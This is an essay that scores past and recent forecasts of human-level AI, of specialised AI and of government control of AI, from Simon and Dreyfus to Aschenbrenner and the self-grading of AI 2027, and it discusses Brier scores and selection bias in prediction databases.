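People have published dates for general AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that, by 2018, AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI. It also counts 19 surveys, the first from 1972. Fewer people have predicted that AI would stay specialised or that governments would take it over, but some of those predictions are old enough to check too.

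### How to score a prediction

Scoring a prediction requires a date and a resolution criterion. If the forecaster also gave a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score:

(p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 0.6 probability that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) during 2025. None did, so his score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 on each.

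The score for a single forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 60 per cent chance fail to happen 40 per cent of the time. An average over many forecasts is better evidence but can still mislead. Suppose that every year from 1956 to 2026 someone gave general AI a 1 per cent chance of arriving that year, and that it arrived in 2026. The forecaster would score 0.0001 in each of the first 70 years and 0.98 in the last, for an excellent average of 0.014, despite having given general AI only a 1 per cent chance in the year it arrived. A long record of correctly predicting that general AI would not arrive in a given year is therefore weak evidence that it never will.

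Few old predictions can be scored numerically. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to judge and rarely came with probabilities. For most of them, one can only check whether the event happened by the deadline and whether the forecaster's reason was sound.

### General AI soon

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, is the usual example of early overconfidence. He wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts, dates this prediction to 1960, though people often date it to a 1965 book. Machines could not do all human work by 1980 or 1985, so the prediction was wrong on either dating.

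But Simon was writing about what would be technically possible. He expected people to keep many jobs because they would still be relatively better at coping with rough surroundings, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problem and serving customers face to face. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) thinks that Simon's predictions about work held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike his predictions about AI. In 1957, for example, Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.

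I. J. Good, one of the codebreakers who wrote the secret report on Tunny, was more careful. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) called it "more probable than not" that someone would build a machine far cleverer than any person before the century ended. No one did, so a probability above 0.5 gives him a Brier score between 0.25 and 1. In 1962 he had guessed 1978, and by 1970 he was guessing 1994, give or take ten years. He judged the method better than the date. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading models are very large neural networks.

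The most extreme forecast of the period may be a fabrication. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. The journalist misspelt the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald", and a researcher who had spent time with him said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. But Minsky was an optimist. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

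Ray Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, is still open. He has kept to that date consistently and has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Language models have already passed for human in short typed conversations, but the bet requires interviews lasting hours. Kurzweil's main reason was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It has, and the extra computing power has helped, though better training methods have also mattered. If he wins, it will show that a machine can hold a convincing conversation, which is less than AGI as commonly defined.

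### Specialised systems, or nothing general for decades

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimists in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. AI programs at the time followed explicit rules that people had written, and Dreyfus argued that human intelligence does not work that way. Historians disagree about how good his arguments were. Muehlhauser read the original and found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

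Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. His claim has held up well for those methods, since hand-written rules never produced general intelligence, but not for digital computers in general. Ordinary digital computers now translate and recognise images using rules they learned from examples.

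The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that computers could not translate because translation needs intuition, which he said they could not have. People now use machine translation every day, whether or not it involves intuition.

The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government in 1973. He thought that methods that worked on small problems would fail on large ones because the number of possibilities grows explosively, and he was especially doubtful about general-purpose robots. For the next two decades he looked right. The successful programs of the 1980s were expert systems for narrow jobs, such as R1, which helped configure computer orders and was saving its owner about $40 million a year by 1986. Lighthill's reason looks weaker now, because although exhaustive search is still impractical for most large problems, programs such as AlphaGo learned to estimate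 which possibilities were worth examining.

His report also helped bring about what it predicted. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, it was the basis for ending government support for AI research at all but two British universities. A pessimistic forecast that a government acts on is hard to score, because nobody knows what the research it stopped funding would have found.

In 2002, Langlois predicted on economic grounds that it would still make sense to build machines that were "idiots-savants", brilliant at one well-defined task, even if AI could do more. This described the next twenty years well. Since then, companies have found that one general-purpose model can serve millions of customers with different needs, so it now often makes more economic sense to build general systems. This change also counts against Eric Drexler's 2019 expectation that specialised systems would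 supply most AI services.

The US government's 2016 report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, endorsed what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. Since "decades" means at least twenty years, the prediction can't be confirmed before 2036, though general AI before then would refute it. The expert support it relied on has since weakened. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2061, and in the latest survey that date had moved up to 2042.

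Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, wrote in Project Syndicate in 2017 that AGI was "certainly not in our foreseeable future" because it was too difficult. She gave no date and no specific obstacle, so neither the forecast nor the reason can be tested. She also made some testable predictions, including that many more programs like the old expert systems would offer cheap legal advice and wider access to medical advice. She was right about the services, since millions of people now ask AI about the law and their health, but they mostly use general-purpose chatbots instead of the specialised programs she expected.

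The closest match to the whole prediction comes from COSM, a 2021 technology conference. Mind Matters' *The Great Race for Military AI and Quantum Computing Is On* reports that Robert Marks, an engineer whose research centre hosted the event, said that AI would never be sentient or understand what it was doing. He also urged the United States to develop military AI, including autonomous weapons. The article, published on a site connected to his centre, concludes that nobody should expect AGI soon, if ever.

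Marks's reason was that every computer shares the theoretical limits of Turing's original machine. That is true, but as far as anyone knows, people share those limits too. His remarks about sentience are about awareness, not generality. He was right that armed forces would want AI, but he did not predict that they would keep it from everyone else.

Two other forecasts in the article have dates. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, expected that quantum computers could break current encryption within five to ten years, or between 2026 and 2031. Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's software chief, said that America had no chance of competing with China in 15 to 20 years and that the race was "already over". His deadline is far off, but his claim that the race was over looks wrong, since Anthropic's chief executive put the American lead at six to twelve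 months in late 2026.

### Governments taking control

The oldest forecast of military AI dates from 1960, when the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much problem solving of military significance until 1980. The first automatic Phalanx guns entered service in 1980, but choosing when to shoot at a missile is a small part of military problem solving, so whether the estimate was right depends on what "much" means.

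The best-known recent forecast came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted in his 2024 essays that there would be "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He argued that start-ups could not protect the technology from foreign spies, and that the government would step in once it understood the stakes. By the end of 2026, security worries had led officials to test frontier models and limit access to some of them, which supports his reasoning, but companies still built and owned the models. "Some form of" is also vague. He thought the project might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with its defence contractors, so an optimistic scorer could count a much closer version of the present arrangements as a success.

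In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. This was a proposal, so it can't be judged as a prediction, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that a state project is coming. Congress has not created such a programme. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the nearest equivalent, but AGI is not its stated aim, and it relies on private companies for much of the technology.

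*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a government role in detail. Its authors have always called it a scenario, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland said when they introduced it that they were highly uncertain. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each is unlikely. The timeline, however, was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

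In the scenario, China brings its AI companies together in a single state-directed effort in mid-2026. No such effort is publicly known, and firms such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have continued to release competing models. The leading American company in the scenario remains private, but officials join a committee that oversees it in 2027. Even with this close state involvement, the government does not keep all advanced AI for itself, because the public still gets a smaller version of the company's best model a few months later.

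### Results so far

The table scores the main forecasts as of late 2026, assuming that current systems do not yet count as AGI.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result | Did the reason hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General AI soon** | | | |
| Simon: machines able to do any human work | 1980 or 1985 | Failed | His economics did, his technical optimism did not |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine more likely than not | End of 2000 | Failed | Neural networks were a good guess, the speed was not |
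| Minsky (disputed): average human intelligence | 1978 | Failed, if he said it | He gave none |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open | Partly |
| **Specialised only, or not for decades** | | | |
| Dreyfus: rule-following programs will not become general | None | Right so far | Yes, for those programs |
| Lighthill: general-purpose robots out of reach | None fixed | Right for decades | Partly |
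| US government: AGI at least decades away | 2036 at the earliest | Open | The expert consensus has moved earlier |
| Boden: AGI not in the foreseeable future | None | Cannot be scored | Too general to test |
| Marks: AI will never understand | None | Cannot be scored | No, people may have the same limits |
| **State control** | | | |
| Aschenbrenner: some form of government AGI project | End of 2028 | Open | Partly |
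| Congressional commission: fund a Manhattan Project for AGI | None | Not adopted | Not a forecast |
| *AI 2027*: China combines its AI companies | Mid-2026 | Failed, on public evidence | Its Chinese firms have kept up by competing |
| *AI 2027*: officials help oversee the leading US company | 2027 | Open | Too early to judge |

Every forecast of general AI whose deadline has passed was wrong. No sceptical forecast has clearly failed, but most had no deadline, so they could not fail in the same way. It is fairer to compare what each group expected in the meantime. The optimists expected progress in chess and logic to lead quickly to everything else, which it did not. The sceptics mostly expected AI to become useful through the addition of more specialised programs, and did not foresee a single model that would write software, translate letters and answer medical questions.

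Hardly anyone has predicted both that advanced computing will produce only specialised systems and that governments will hold them. Aschenbrenner, the commission and *AI 2027* predicted that governments would become involved because general AI was coming. Sceptics of general AI did not say that governments would keep the specialised systems for themselves. Marks came closest to the full prediction, but he too said nothing about keeping the public out. There is therefore no real track record for the combined prediction, only for its parts.

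### A database of 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to measure how good AI forecasts are, using a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the middle of any range. If a forecaster gave a date only for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

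Forecasts of when AI would arrive often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 forecasts labelled as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39 per cent). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, which fitted earlier research on expertise. People become good at judgements they make repeatedly with quick feedback, which isn't available for predictions of when AGI will arrive.

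They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of 55 forecasts (22 per cent) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison between experts and others turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. The pair had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Good and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was an error, and Armstrong produced new figures for four groups of forecasters:

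| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that researchers who had chosen to work on AGI expected it around two decades sooner, at the median, than other AI researchers did. This is unsurprising, since few people would devote a career to something they thought was a century away. The samples are small, and they cover only what people believed, not which group was right.

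AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes a second problem with the comparison with failed forecasts. Suppose that in each of 1990, 2000 and 2010, ten people predict AI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 30. By 2015, twenty of the 10-year forecasts have failed, along with ten of the 20-year forecasts and none of the 30-year ones. The failed forecasts are shorter on average than the rest because short forecasts expire first, even though people made the same predictions each time. The similarity that Armstrong and Sotala found therefore does not show that recent forecasts share the faults of the old ones.

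Forecasts from before and after 2000 had similar distributions, which is some evidence that people were not learning much from events. But all six forecasts from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling above or below the median, all six would fall below it only 1 time in 64, so the early pioneers probably were unusually optimistic.

Even the median predicted date depends on how one interprets the statements. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, it was 2030. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same data, instead records the earliest year by which each person considered AI more likely than not, and its median is 2037.

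### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contained enough numbers for its authors to check it within a year. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) scores each result relative to the scenario's pace, so 0.5 means that the world moved half as fast as predicted. It puts overall progress in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
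|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75 per cent, but the paper favours averaging by category, so that computing power does not count for nearly half the result.

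The scenario's central event is a "takeoff" in 2027, the period from AI that can do all programming to superintelligence. The authors published the scenario 21 months before the takeoff was due to start, in January 2027. At 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would start at the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

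The AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research also fell behind its forecast, largely because its starting estimate was too high. After the project published the forecast, METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The project told a reader that this result lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of that year was only about as high as its original estimate for the beginning.

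The length of programming task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time was roughly on schedule against the team's intended forecast (1.04, where 1 is on schedule), but behind (0.66) against a graph they had shared, which contained an error. Being on schedule so far may not mean much, because the forecast curve gets steeper, reaching about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026. METR's figure in May was 3.1 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If that doubled twice by December, it would be about 12 hours, a tenth of the forecast.

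The scenario's financial forecasts have been closer. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, and Anthropic had already passed $47 billion in May. One of the graders later said, in reply to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that company valuations were about on track.

Forecasters who grade themselves have an interest in the result, but these forecasters published their spreadsheet and reported an unflattering score. Kokotajlo had also made earlier predictions, in 2021, about what AI would be like in each of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, says that he got nearly everything right, but lists some misses. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He also expected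 AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that happened in 2022.

### Have recent experts been too cautious?

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is also substantially underestimating AI progress. For example, AI nearly reached the panel's forecast for task length seven months early.

Experts have been too pessimistic about AI's progress in language and programming, and too optimistic about some physical tasks. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI forecasting, reports that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares predictions from a 2016 expert survey with what had happened by 2023. Experts had expected AI to write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list, by 2026, and it could do so by 2021. They had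 also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none had by 2023.

Forecasters overestimated AI benchmark scores in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They expected the best model to score 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by December, but it scored 81. However, they predicted only about half of what AI companies earned. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions an earlier analysis of 64 questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon.

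Experts who underestimate next year's test scores may not be equally wrong about AGI. Someone could expect high scores and still think AGI is far away, because tests leave out much of what people do. The institute's finding is a good reason to doubt its panel's later dates, but it does not show how many years to subtract.

A single wrong input can also ruin a careful forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might transform the economy by predicting spending, the price of computing and improvements in algorithms. She was close on the first two. A comment under a copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a later review, which found that algorithms had improved by about 200 per cent a year, not the 30 per cent she assumed. Over five years, that is a 243-fold improvement instead of 3.7-fold. Her figure came mainly from a single image-recognition task where the easy gains had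 already been made.

### Famous failures and the forecasts nobody quotes

Simon's twenty years and Minsky's disputed eight are famous because they are funny now. In 1972 Donald Michie, another of the Tunny codebreakers, polled British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the number who chose each period for AI at the level of an adult human:

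| Time until adult-level AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

Of the 63 people who answered Michie's survey, 46 (73 per cent) expected AGI to take more than 20 years. The largest group, 26 people, chose more than 50 years, and they were right if AGI had not arrived by 2022. The typical researcher of the early 1970s was therefore much less optimistic than the quotations suggest, though the median is hard to interpret because Michie offered no option between 20 and 50 years.

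Most early publications in the field gave no date, as Muehlhauser points out, perhaps because people who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that such effects make published dates less than a decade too early. Even large collections of predictions draw mostly on a few groups. Of 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser classified, 46 came from the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, or one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

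Researchers can introduce the same bias when they collect forecasts. AI Impacts (2015) found that the database included Kurzweil's prediction from the Turing test bet but left out Kapor, who bet against him. A collection that counts "AI by 2029" but not "no AI by 2029" will make forecasters look more optimistic than they are.

### Vague wording and moving definitions

Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judged this mostly false, but added that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to evaluate. A model can answer questions about law and chemistry better than anyone alive and still be unable to run a small shop, so the prediction needs a test for "smarter". The same list includes a bet by the programmer Victor Taelin that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove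 theorems with a computer as competently as he could. This definition can be tested, and the list judged the prediction false, but a system that met the definition might not have been good at anything else.

Definitions also change after machines succeed. Many researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that a program that mastered chess would have reached the core of human thought. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing else, which showed that chess was a bad test of general intelligence, and people rightly stopped treating it as one.

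In *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed*, Knight (2019) interviewed Boris Katz, an MIT researcher who thought that learning statistical patterns from text would never give machines real understanding. As a test, Katz offered sentences in which a book won't fit in a box because "it" is too small or too big. People know that "it" means the box in the first case and the book in the second. Katz said that this often takes a deep understanding of the world that machines did not have. Language models trained mainly on text now handle such sentences easily. This could mean that they have some of the understanding Katz meant, or that the test did not require it. But if we choose the second explanation every time a machine passes a test, no test result could show that Katz was wrong.

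A sceptical forecast can be accurate when it names a specific task and period. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The committee was right, even though machines can now do this task, because it had ruled it out only for the near future.
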